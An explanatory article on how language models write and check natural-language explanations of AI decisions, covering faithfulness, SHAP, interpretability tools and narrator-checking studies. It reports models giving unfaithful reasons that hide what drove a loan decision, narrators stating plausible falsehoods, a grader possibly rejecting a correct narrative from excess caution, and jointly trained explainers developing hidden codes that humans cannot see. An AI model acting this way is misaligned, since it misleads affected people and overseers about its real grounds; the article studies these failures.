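# Natural-Language Explanations of AI Decisions: How Language Models Write Them and How They Can Be Checked

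## What is a natural-language justification, and when is it faithful?

A natural-language justification, or natural-language explanation, gives reasons in ordinary prose for an AI model's output. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. For years, the field mostly explained decisions with numbers and pictures, such as a score for each input, a highlighted phrase, or a heat map over an image. Large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, have made prose explanations easy to produce because they can write fluent reasons for almost any decision, whether their own or another system's.

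A bank might use a risk model to estimate how likely an applicant is to fail to repay a loan. If the estimate is high and the bank refuses the loan, the applicant may ask why. A language model can answer in seconds that the applicant has missed payments before and that the loan is large. A human loan officer might give the same answer. But the answer is also a claim about how the risk model reached its estimate, and readers can't tell from the wording whether that claim is true or whether the estimate depended on something else, such as the applicant's postcode.

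Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found this in language models acting as loan officers. They took 2,500 synthetic applications and made pairs that differed in one attribute. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other in a pair that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Neither of its written explanations gave religion as a reason. Both focused on the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a minor one, outweighed by good credit, in the approval.

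One flipped pair proves little, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Across all the applications, however, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A language model also wrote the paired versions, so some pairs may differ in more than the intended attribute, a fault that led a quality check to reject 42% of the candidate attributes. The effect is small, and debt may well have decided the outcome for many applicants, but an applicant with only one of those two texts could not tell whether it had.

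### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers have often conflated two properties of explanations, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use these existing terms and call for keeping the two properties apart. The debt-to-income texts are plausible but, for the flipped pair, unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds.

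Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing a justification's faithfulness by comparing it with reasons collected from people. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can only say how they think the decision ought to be made. Suppose the bank's model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but loan officers would attribute the refusal to missed payments. A false justification that cites missed payments would then match the human answer perfectly, and a true one that cites the postcode would score zero. The problem is worst when the model is wrong, because human reasons for the right answer cannot account for a wrong one. This is also when an explanation would be most useful.

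An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model works.

Some evidence suggests that the two properties can conflict in practice. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Sun compared several ways of highlighting the input words that mattered to a model. Highlights that link pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but with a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one test of faithfulness, which deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the model's confidence falls.

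Agreement with people is a rough measure even of plausibility. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a patient may accept a jargon-filled medical explanation that a doctor would immediately recognize as flawed. On contested questions, such as whether a post counts as hate speech, sensible people give different reasons, so scoring explanations against a single reference text penalizes valid answers.

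Faithfulness comes in degrees. A written explanation is far shorter than the computation behind it, so it always leaves something out, and a critic can discredit any explanation method by finding one input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call that exercise unproductive. They would instead ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This is hard to measure because no record of a model's true reasoning exists in words. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ, and Sun describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

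### The first written rationales

Early expert systems largely avoided this difficulty. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-coded rules it had used to reach a diagnosis, so its explanation described the actual computation. A neural network has no such rules to list, so researchers began to collect examples of human reasons and train networks to imitate them.

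*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is an influential early collection of human-written explanations. It extends a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw each pair with its correct label and wrote why the label was right. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction, and the worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

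The workers were explaining the sentences, with no model in front of them, so a network that learns from their texts learns what a plausible reason looks like. In one of the paper's experiments, a network received only the second sentence of each pair and so could not compare the two. It still got 66 of the first 100 test labels right, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" tend to give a contradiction away. When the same kind of network had to write explanations, only about 7 in 100 were correct. Camburu and colleagues took this as a sign that correct explanations are harder to produce from such cues than correct labels. The experiment also shows that a label can rest on a cue that no human-written reason would mention.

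### Feature attribution and SHAP

The bank's risk model takes a few numbers and returns one, and for models like that a more exact kind of answer is available. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it moved the output. The commonest method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Suppose the model's average predicted risk over all applicants is 0.30, and its prediction for this applicant is 0.57. SHAP divides the difference of 0.27 among the features:

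| | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | +0.22 |
| Loan size | +0.10 |
| Income | −0.05 |
| Prediction for this applicant | 0.57 |

Missed payments and the size of the loan pushed the estimate up, and the applicant's income pulled it down a little. The attributions always add up in this way. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$, $\phi_0$ the average prediction and $\phi_i$ the attribution of feature $i$, then

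$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i .$$

To get the individual scores, imagine starting with no information about the applicant, so that the best guess at the model's output is the average, 0.30. Now reveal the features one at a time and note how the guess changes. The order can matter. Say that missed payments raise the guess by 0.18 if the loan size is still unknown, but by 0.26 if it is already known, because the model treats a large loan to a late payer as especially risky. Missed payments come before loan size in half of all possible orders and after it in the other half, so their attribution is the average, 0.22. As a formula, with $v(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $M$ for the number of features:

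$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. These averages are Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

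The theorem takes $v(S)$ as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of $v(S)$ is open and affects the result. Someone has to decide what an "unknown" income means. A common shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee also use, is to treat the features as independent and fill in incomes from other applicants. This can create combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a huge loan on a tiny salary. The starting point is also a choice, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that it is typically the average output but can be the output for some baseline input. Two competent analysts can therefore produce different tables for the same refusal.

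To find the risk the model would predict if the applicant had always paid on time, one has to change the payment history in the input and run the model again. Researchers call such an altered input a counterfactual input, and the paired loan applications about religion were an example. Subtracting 0.22 from 0.57 gives 0.35, which is not the same as that predicted risk, because 0.22 is an average over orders and an unknown payment history is different from a clean one.

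### What happens inside a language model

SHAP relates a model's inputs to its outputs but leaves out the computation between them. Much research on language models now focuses on that computation.

The model's software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the two parts of a standard layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "ratio" can pick up something from "debt" a few words earlier. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

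$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Each layer of the network adds to a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the network converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token. The software uses these to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A model asked to decide on a loan and then justify its decision generates both the decision and the justification this way, one token at a time.

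Whatever determined the decision passed through these activations. But they are unlabeled, and single entries help little because an individual neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

**Sparse autoencoder features** are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to reconstruct an activation $h$. Its encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder $D$ adds up one direction for each nonzero entry. Training minimizes $\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes the entries of $z$ toward zero. Each direction is a feature (different from an input feature such as income) and tends to stand for one recognizable concept, such as overdue bills. People or language models name a feature based on the texts that activate it most, so the name is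 a guess. Barez and colleagues add that as many as 10 to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder almost never activate.

**Activation patching** tests whether an activation causes a model's output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, saves an activation from one run, and puts it in the same place in the other. With the two applications that differ in the sentence about religion, if an activation from the approved run turns the rejection into an approval, that activation carries the difference that changed the decision. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) patches every layer to find where a model computes whether a text is positive or negative. A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one, because networks often have redundant pathways.

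**Steering** adds a vector to an activation to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes this as $h' = h + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. One way to obtain $v$ is to subtract the model's activations on negative texts from those on positive ones (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). If adding a "late payer" direction makes approvals rarer, the direction can influence the decision, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on it for this applicant. Other directions may also carry the same concept.

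### Before the answer or after it

Sun separates systems by whether the model writes its justification before or after the answer. In a predict-then-explain system, the answer is fixed before the explanation begins, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer, though it may describe what did. In an explain-then-predict system, the model writes the explanation first and produces the answer with that explanation in its input, so the explanation may have influenced the answer. Chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer, also follows this order. Researchers introduced it mainly to improve accuracy on hard problems, and its use as an explanation was a by-product.

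Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on their sentence pairs. When the network predicted the label first, it got 83.96% of the labels right, and 34.68% of its explanations were correct in a sample of correctly labeled pairs. When one network wrote an explanation and a second network inferred the label from that explanation alone, label accuracy fell to 81.59% and the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. Adding an attention mechanism raised that share to 64.27%. The comparison is imperfect because the team had tuned the first system for its labels and the second for its explanations. Human readers counted an explanation as correct if it made a sound argument about the two sentences.

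A model's stated reasons may not be its real reasons, even when it writes them before the decision. The loan texts that left out religion were chains of thought. When Claude Sonnet 4 produced its decision, its input still contained the whole application along with the reasoning, so the sentence about religion could affect the decision directly. That sentence could also have biased the reasoning from the start, which would explain why one text treated the ratio as grounds for rejection and the other treated the same ratio as harmless.

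### Four ways to pair a language model with an explanation

Systems that produce justifications differ in what the language model works from, and this decides what a reader can check.

In the simplest pairing, the language model is a narrator that had no part in the decision and only rewords the output of an explanation method, such as the SHAP table above. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave language models a table of the four most important features, with their SHAP values, and asked for a story of about ten sentences. Anyone can check such a story against the table, feature by feature, but a story that matches the table is faithful to the risk model only as far as the table is right. The stories also contain claims that the table cannot confirm, because the researchers asked for short suggestions as to why each feature might matter. In the loan case,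 a narrator might add that missed payments point to a strained household budget, even though the risk model may contain no such reasoning.

A second approach builds the explanation into the computation, so the answer must depend on it. The two-network system for sentence pairs is an early example. Its second network predicted the label from the explanation alone, so a hidden cue in the sentences could affect the label only through the explanation. It is still unclear why the first network wrote the explanation it did.

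In self-explanation, the model that gave the answer also writes the reasons, without a separate method. This takes little effort and works for any question, but there is no table to check the text against. Herrewijnen and colleagues call such texts "highly plausible, questionably faithful", partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about that process. This may be too strong, since attention gives later tokens access to what the network computed at earlier ones, and the explanation could therefore draw on some trace of how the decision was made. Whether models have such privileged access (information about themselves that an outsider cannot get from their inputs and outputs) has to be tested by experiment. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report an advantage of this kind. They measured simulatability,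 which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. They also found 5 to 15% of self-explanations to be highly misleading.

In the remaining pairing, a language model describes a network's internal states. It is given material from inside the network, such as an activation or the texts that most strongly activate a sparse autoencoder feature, and writes down what that material represents. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) uses the term "verbalization" for decoding activations into natural language, and an activation verbalizer is a language model trained to do this. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains the verbalizer together with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone, which favors descriptions that contain the information in the activation. Applied to the loan decisions,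 a method like this might mention religion where the model's own reasoning mentioned only debt. But the verbalizer is also a language model and can confabulate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones, so it might just as easily mention religion when religion had played no part in the decision.

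## How does a language model turn feature attributions into prose, and what does it get wrong?

Once the decision and its SHAP table exist, a narrator turns the numbers into a few paragraphs that the applicant can read.

Every system follows much the same steps. A developer trains the predictor, often a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. SHAP scores each feature for one applicant. A script ranks the features by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top three or four. It then writes a prompt with those scores, the applicant's values, a description of the data, the meaning of each feature and usually some averages for comparison. A language model turns the prompt into a narrative. In more careful systems, a program checks the narrative against the table before anyone reads it.

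A narrator needs the descriptions and averages to interpret feature names and values. For example, one column in a common dataset on school students is named "Walc", which means weekend alcohol consumption. A loan of 48 months is clearly long only when compared with the roughly 18 months that approved applicants asked for on average.

### XAIstories and the people who read them

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) built an early version with GPT-4 and called the results XAIstories, from XAI, short for explainable AI. For tabular data, they produced "SHAPstories" by prompting the model for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about the features with the largest SHAP values.

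For images, they used counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change that flips the output, and called the resulting texts CFstories. Their software divided a picture into labeled segments, blurred each one in turn and ran the classifier again. One classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and it changed its answer when the software blurred a cloud. Given that result and a description of the picture, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud's shape and position might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring showed that the cloud affected the classification, but GPT-4 added the explanation about the trail itself.

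Readers generally found the stories convincing. In the image survey, 82 people first wrote their own account of each mistake, and about 75% of the time they found GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own. The figure was still 67% when GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual, and so without any information about what had changed the classifier's answer. In a second survey, lay readers found SHAPstories convincing in 93% of cases. Data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, found them convincing in 78%, and five objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct.

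A fourth survey tested comprehension. It asked 68 people about a credit model, with answers that the researchers could check against the model's behavior:

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the decision | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |

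The first two differences are statistically significant. When the same people made the credit decision themselves, they agreed with the model 44.1% of the time in both conditions. So the prose seems to convey the content of a SHAP table to lay readers better than the standard plot, at least when the prose is accurate.

In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-4 wrote that a rejected loan applicant lives "in their own house", but the applicant's data list the housing as rented. The error makes the applicant look more secure than the data do. It also reads as smoothly as the surrounding text, so a survey about how convincing the story is will not reliably catch it.

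### Checking a story against its table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison. A second language model, the extractor, reads the finished narrative without seeing the SHAP values and fills in a form. For each feature, it records the rank (how important the feature is according to the text), the sign (whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down) and the value (the applicant's figure, if given). Ordinary code then compares the form with the table.

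Take the refused loan again, where missed payments added 0.22 to the predicted risk, loan size added 0.10 and income took off 0.05. Suppose the applicant has missed three payments, wants to borrow €20,000 and earns €2,900 a month, and a narrator writes:

> The model put your risk of default at 57%. The main reason was your three missed payments. The size of your loan raised the risk further. Your income of €2,900 a month also counted against you, because a low income signals risk.

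The extractor's form and the true table compare like this:

| Feature | Rank (text / table) | Sign (text / table) | Value (text / data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 / 1 | + / + | 3 / 3 |
| Loan size | 2 / 2 | + / + | none / €20,000 |
| Income | 3 / 3 | **+ / −** | €2,900 / €2,900 |

Each accuracy is the number of correct entries divided by the number of entries that the extractor could find. If $x_j$ is the entry for feature $j$ in the text, $x_j^*$ the true one, and $\varnothing$ a blank, then

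$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{j : x_j = x_j^*\}}{\#\{j : x_j \neq \varnothing\}} .$$

Rank accuracy here is 3/3. Value accuracy is 2/2, because the story omits the loan amount and missing values aren't counted. Sign accuracy is 2/3. The one error is serious for the applicant, who now thinks that a low income contributed to the refusal, when income was the only one of the three features that helped the application.

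Before relying on their extractor, GPT-4o, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it on 60 narratives generated from tables with shuffled SHAP values and 60 they had written themselves. It flagged all of the generated narratives and eight of the human-written ones. Seven of those eight contained real mistakes or wording too vague to settle, so only one was a false alarm. On unaltered tables, the four language models got between 96% and nearly 100% of signs right, compared with about 97% for the human writers. The models were worse at rank, with 82 to 91% correct compared with 94 to 97%, though rank accuracy slightly overstates the problem because swapping two features counts as two errors.

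A more direct method is to ask a language model whether the narrative is accurate. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses one GPT-4o system, the Narrator, to write the narrative and another, the Grader, to check it. The Narrator receives each feature's name, value and SHAP contribution, along with a few sample narratives in the user's preferred style. The Grader scores the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency (how closely the style matches the samples) and conciseness. If the grade is too low, the software can show the original chart instead. On 50 test cases that people had labeled for accuracy, the Grader matched their labels on 48. It passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones.

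With no samples to imitate, the Narrator scored 4.00 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.47 for fluency. One handwritten sample raised fluency to 3.62 and lowered accuracy to 3.29. Adding a machine-written sample that had already passed the Grader brought accuracy back to 3.80. Zytek and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between style and accuracy, but some of the lost accuracy may reflect grading errors. The samples for one dataset, about malware in PDF files, used phrases such as "the larger file size". The Grader had no information about typical file sizes, and in the two best settings it gave every narrative for that dataset a zero. It also rejected a narrative about a mushroom, even though the narrative matched the SHAP table. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o cautious about poisonous mushrooms, but they did not test this.

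Extraction avoids some of this because the language model only has to identify what a text contains, and code does the evaluation. Extraction also shows which feature is wrong, so a program can prompt for a correction.

### Sending errors back

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the extraction check in a revision loop. A Narrator writes the story. A Faithful Evaluator extracts ranks, signs and values, compares them with the table, and reports any errors, such as a wrong value for the feature "savings". An optional Faithful Critic adds instructions for fixing them, such as which sentence to move or which influence to reverse. An optional Coherence Agent suggests changes to improve the flow. The Narrator then rewrites the story, and the loop repeats.

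They started from 100 narratives about five datasets, and used the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the Evaluator found 30 of the 100 unfaithful at the start. What happened after two rewrites depended on who gave the feedback:

| Feedback to the Narrator | Unfaithful narratives left, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 3 |
| Evaluator and Critic | 9 |
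| Evaluator, Critic and Coherence Agent | 28 |

He and Martens had expected the Critic to help, but its instructions were sometimes too narrow. In one narrative, the sentences were already in the right order, and the error was the phrase "most critically", which introduced the least important feature. The Critic kept returning instructions to reorder the sentences, and the Narrator changed nothing. With only the Evaluator's vague feedback, Claude often reworded the passage and fixed it. Weaker models did need the detailed instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 narratives unfaithful without the Critic and 5 with it.

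The Coherence Agent undid nearly all of the gain, with rank accuracy falling from 0.905 to 0.860. It suggested grouping similar features, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes suggested reversing a feature's influence to make the story fit common sense. This is direct evidence that improving the prose of an explanation can make it less faithful.

The reduction from 30 to 3 may overstate the improvement, because the same Evaluator guides the rewriting and counts the remaining errors, so the count leaves out any mistake it fails to detect. He and Martens inspected the stories that the Evaluator flagged and found that many were arguably correct but vaguely worded, with "slightly" for one feature and "minor" for the next. They did not search the approved stories for missed errors, relying on the earlier finding that such misses are rare. Part of the improvement also came from plainer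 wording, such as "the second most impactful factor", which makes extraction easier and probably helps human readers too.

### Plausible falsehoods

Some errors come from the language model's prior assumptions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four models false tables, with the order of the features reversed and every sign flipped. A model that copied its table would be expected to match only about 4% of the original signs. The four models matched between 15 and 31%, because they had changed many of the false signs back without noting it. In the data on school students, they most often corrected the sign for the number of classes a student had failed before. When the table showed that past failures helped a student to pass, the models often wrote that they hurt the student's chances.

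In that experiment the corrections happened to restore the truth. But a predictor can really have learned something odd, and then the same kind of correction hides it from the reader. Odd patterns are the most important ones to reveal, because they may be faults in the predictor.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary use, and to whom. They trained random forests on four datasets: German loan applications, a survey of Saudi employees, Portuguese school students, and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with unfavorable predictions. Each prediction came with a decision, such as refusing credit or, hypothetically, denying a promotion. Five language models then explained each decision to the person in at most 250 words, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. A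 sixth model extracted the features' ranks, signs and values from the explanations. The researchers checked its output for 100 explanations by hand and found it fully correct for 94.

| Narrator | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
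| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These figures are averages over features, and each letter has three features, so at 94.4%, as many as one letter in six could have the wrong direction for at least one feature. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But banks and schools that want to keep personal data in-house may prefer a small model that they can run themselves.

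In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a favorable feature as a reason for the unfavorable decision, as with the income in the loan example. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood. The smaller models misrepresented between 51 and 59% of favorable features this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented 3%. In the German data, three entries sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labeled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described them correctly.

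Sometimes nothing in the table justifies the decision. For a third of the students, all three top features pushed toward passing, yet the prompt asked why the school had assigned remedial classes. In these cases, Mistral's two models often described strengths as weaknesses. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Such cases were more common in this study because the researchers set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10% predicted risk of failing, to have enough cases to study. Still, any system with a low threshold will produce some decisions of this kind, and an honest letter would have to explain the threshold.

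### Who gets the wrong explanation

The errors affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o mini said it raised the risk in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because longer experience suggests stability. In the sample, 53% of women and 26% of men had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

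A narrator could produce this gap by treating women differently, or by making the same mistake about everyone with little experience. To find out which, Van den Bulck and colleagues changed the group label in the prompt and left the rest of the profile alone. For age, which showed a similar gap, relabeling young employees as older barely changed the accuracy, from 34 to 32%, so the gap came from the rest of the profile rather than the label. Hiding age, gender and health from the narrator therefore does not solve the problem, and it can cause new errors. Without them, GPT-4o mini more often replaced an employee's real value with one typical of accepted employees, and its value accuracy for women fell from 95.6 to 84.2%.

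Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed none of the 19 significant gaps in faithfulness, but they did treat groups differently in ways that a check of ranks, signs and values cannot detect. In the law school letters, Claude sometimes added that gender and race had played no role in the decision. It did so for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones, and relabeling the non-white applicants as white lowered their figure to 10%. The statement is true, but it takes up space in a 250-word letter. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0% when it did not.

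GPT-4.1 also wrote slightly less positive letters to boys than to girls at the Portuguese schools, and relabeling the girls as boys removed the difference. Only the two most expensive models, with the protected attributes withheld, showed no significant gap between groups, but a small gap could easily go undetected in samples of 100 people.

### When the language model finds the features itself

A language model can write a plausible falsehood about a feature such as savings only if the prompt names that feature. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, removed both the names and the SHAP table. They made small random changes to one person's data, ran the predictor on the altered versions, and put 16 of them in a prompt with the predictor's outputs, labelling the features only A to F. They then asked GPT-4 to infer from these examples which features drove the output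 and to rank them.

Here the language model does the attribution itself, so there is no table of attributions to compare its answer with. Kroeger and colleagues instead checked the answers against the predictor. For a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, they compared GPT-4's ranking with the weights. For neural networks, they slightly altered the features that GPT-4 had ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed.

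Given the same 16 examples, GPT-4 did about as well as LIME, an older attribution method that fits a simple linear model around one input. With 1,000 examples, LIME recovered the logistic regression almost perfectly. GPT-4 also beat SHAP on the logistic regression, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a SHAP value depends on both the feature's weight and how far the person's value is from the average. A correct SHAP ranking therefore need not match the ranking of the weights.

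In another version, GPT-4 received a few inputs along with the feature rankings an existing attribution method had produced for them. Four examples were enough for it to imitate the method on new inputs, presumably including the method's faults. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably do better. The approach still requires querying the predictor, and anyone who can do that can also run LIME or SHAP. Its main advantage is that it needs few queries.

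### What quality scores miss

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the narrator has no attributions. The researchers generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, varying the forecasting model, the language model, the prompt style, and whether the prompt contained SHAP values, LIME values or neither. Prompts without attributions still included the forecast, the input features and some figures on the forecasting model's past performance. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

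| | Average score |
|---|---|
| With SHAP | 4.28 |
| With LIME | 4.28 |
| With no attributions | 4.24 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 4.66 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.29 |
| Written by Llama-3-8B | 3.90 |

Attributions made a significant difference only to scores for relevance for experts, accounting for about 2% of the variation. The choice of language model accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation, depending on the criterion. DeepSeek-R1 was both the top-scoring writer and one of the judges, which may have helped it, although averaging the scores it gave with GPT-4's should limit the effect.

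The judges gave texts written without SHAP attributions almost the same marks as texts that reported what had moved the forecast, even for accuracy. This is a reason to distrust the scores more than a reason to drop SHAP. Without attributions, a language model can only guess why the forecast came out high. It might name winter heating as the cause, and for household electricity such a guess will often be reasonable. The accuracy criterion measures how correctly a text represents the information in its prompt, and a text cannot contradict attributions that were not in the prompt.

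The 660 texts also cover only three weeks in one household, and no human readers rated them. Still, the result fits the image survey, where stories written without the counterfactual convinced most people. A capable language model writes clear, relevant, confident prose whether or not it has information about the predictor, so ratings of clarity and relevance mostly measure how capable the language model is. Checking ranks, signs and values is cruder, but it would at least reveal if someone had replaced the table.

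### What a perfect score leaves open

The check treats the table as correct, an assumption that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state openly, as do He and Martens. But two competent analysts can produce different tables for the same refused loan, and two narrators could then write the applicant conflicting letters, each perfectly accurate to its own table.

A letter can also contain claims that the table does not cover. Van den Bulck and colleagues print one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to a German loan applicant. It has a perfect score, with every rank, sign and value right, and it also gives the correct predicted risk of 70%. It correctly identifies the length of the loan, 48 months, as the strongest factor. The prompt had also asked for advice on what to do next, and the letter recommends a loan of about 18 months as the most effective way to improve the chances of approval. That may be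 good advice, but it could only be confirmed by running the predictor again with the shorter loan. The letter also recommends borrowing less. The loan amount was not among the top three features, so Claude had no SHAP value to show whether it had counted for or against the applicant.

Narrators also add reasons of their own. In the faulty loan letter, a program can catch the false claim that income counted against the applicant, but not the added reason, "because a low income signals risk". Even with the sign corrected, the narrator could write that income helped because a steady salary shows reliability, and that reason is just as hard to check.

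Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score such reasons by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 extracted reasons to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently for the reasons narrators gave when explaining the reversed tables, probably because the narrators had found sensible-sounding grounds for false claims. He and Martens got similarly uninformative results and dropped the measure. Even a working measure would show only that a reason is plausible, and a plausible reason such as "a low income signals risk" can still be wrong about the decision.

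## Can the explanation be made part of the computation?

A narrator's letter plays no part in the decision it explains, so the bank could delete or replace the letter and the refusal would stand. Some researchers have therefore built systems that compute the answer from the explanation. Changing the explanation can then change the answer, and a fact left out of the explanation should have no effect. How well this works depends on how much information can be hidden in the explanation or reach the answer without passing through it.

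### Rationales that a classifier has to use

The idea is older than large language models. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) traces one such design to 2016. An extractor selects part of a text, called the rationale, and a classifier predicts the answer from those words alone. If the extractor selects only the sentence about missed payments, the classifier does not receive the sentence about the applicant's religion. In *Why do you think that?* (2020), Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych had a model solve the task from each candidate rationale separately and learn to give the highest scores to those that worked best. The results on three datasets were competitive with those of a standard BERT, a language model widely used at the time.

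Camburu and colleagues built a two-network system for sentence pairs. One network writes the rationale in its own words, which gives it much more freedom. The other, a classifier, still bases its answer only on the rationale, but perhaps not on what the rationale means to a person.

Suppose a bank trains a writer and a classifier together and rewards them only for correct predictions. The writer could learn to put "The applicant has debts" when the applicant's postcode has many defaults, and "This applicant has debts" otherwise. The classifier could learn to reject the application whenever the text starts with "The". A loan officer would see the same reason in both files, even though the postcode decided the outcome. An extractor can also leak information, for instance by selecting a comma whenever the risk is high. Such a code can develop without anyone intending it, because it raises accuracy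 and the training objective doesn't penalize it. *What to Learn, and How* names information leakage as a risk of training the two parts together. Training them separately removes the incentive to develop a code.

A more basic problem remains, which *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) raises against such "faithful-by-construction" pipelines. To give a sensible reason for refusing a loan, the writer must first implicitly predict that the loan should be refused. Much of the decision then happens inside the writer, where nothing explains it, and the classifier recovers the decision from the text. The paper also found that rationales written this way were less indicative of the label than those from a model that produced label and rationale together.

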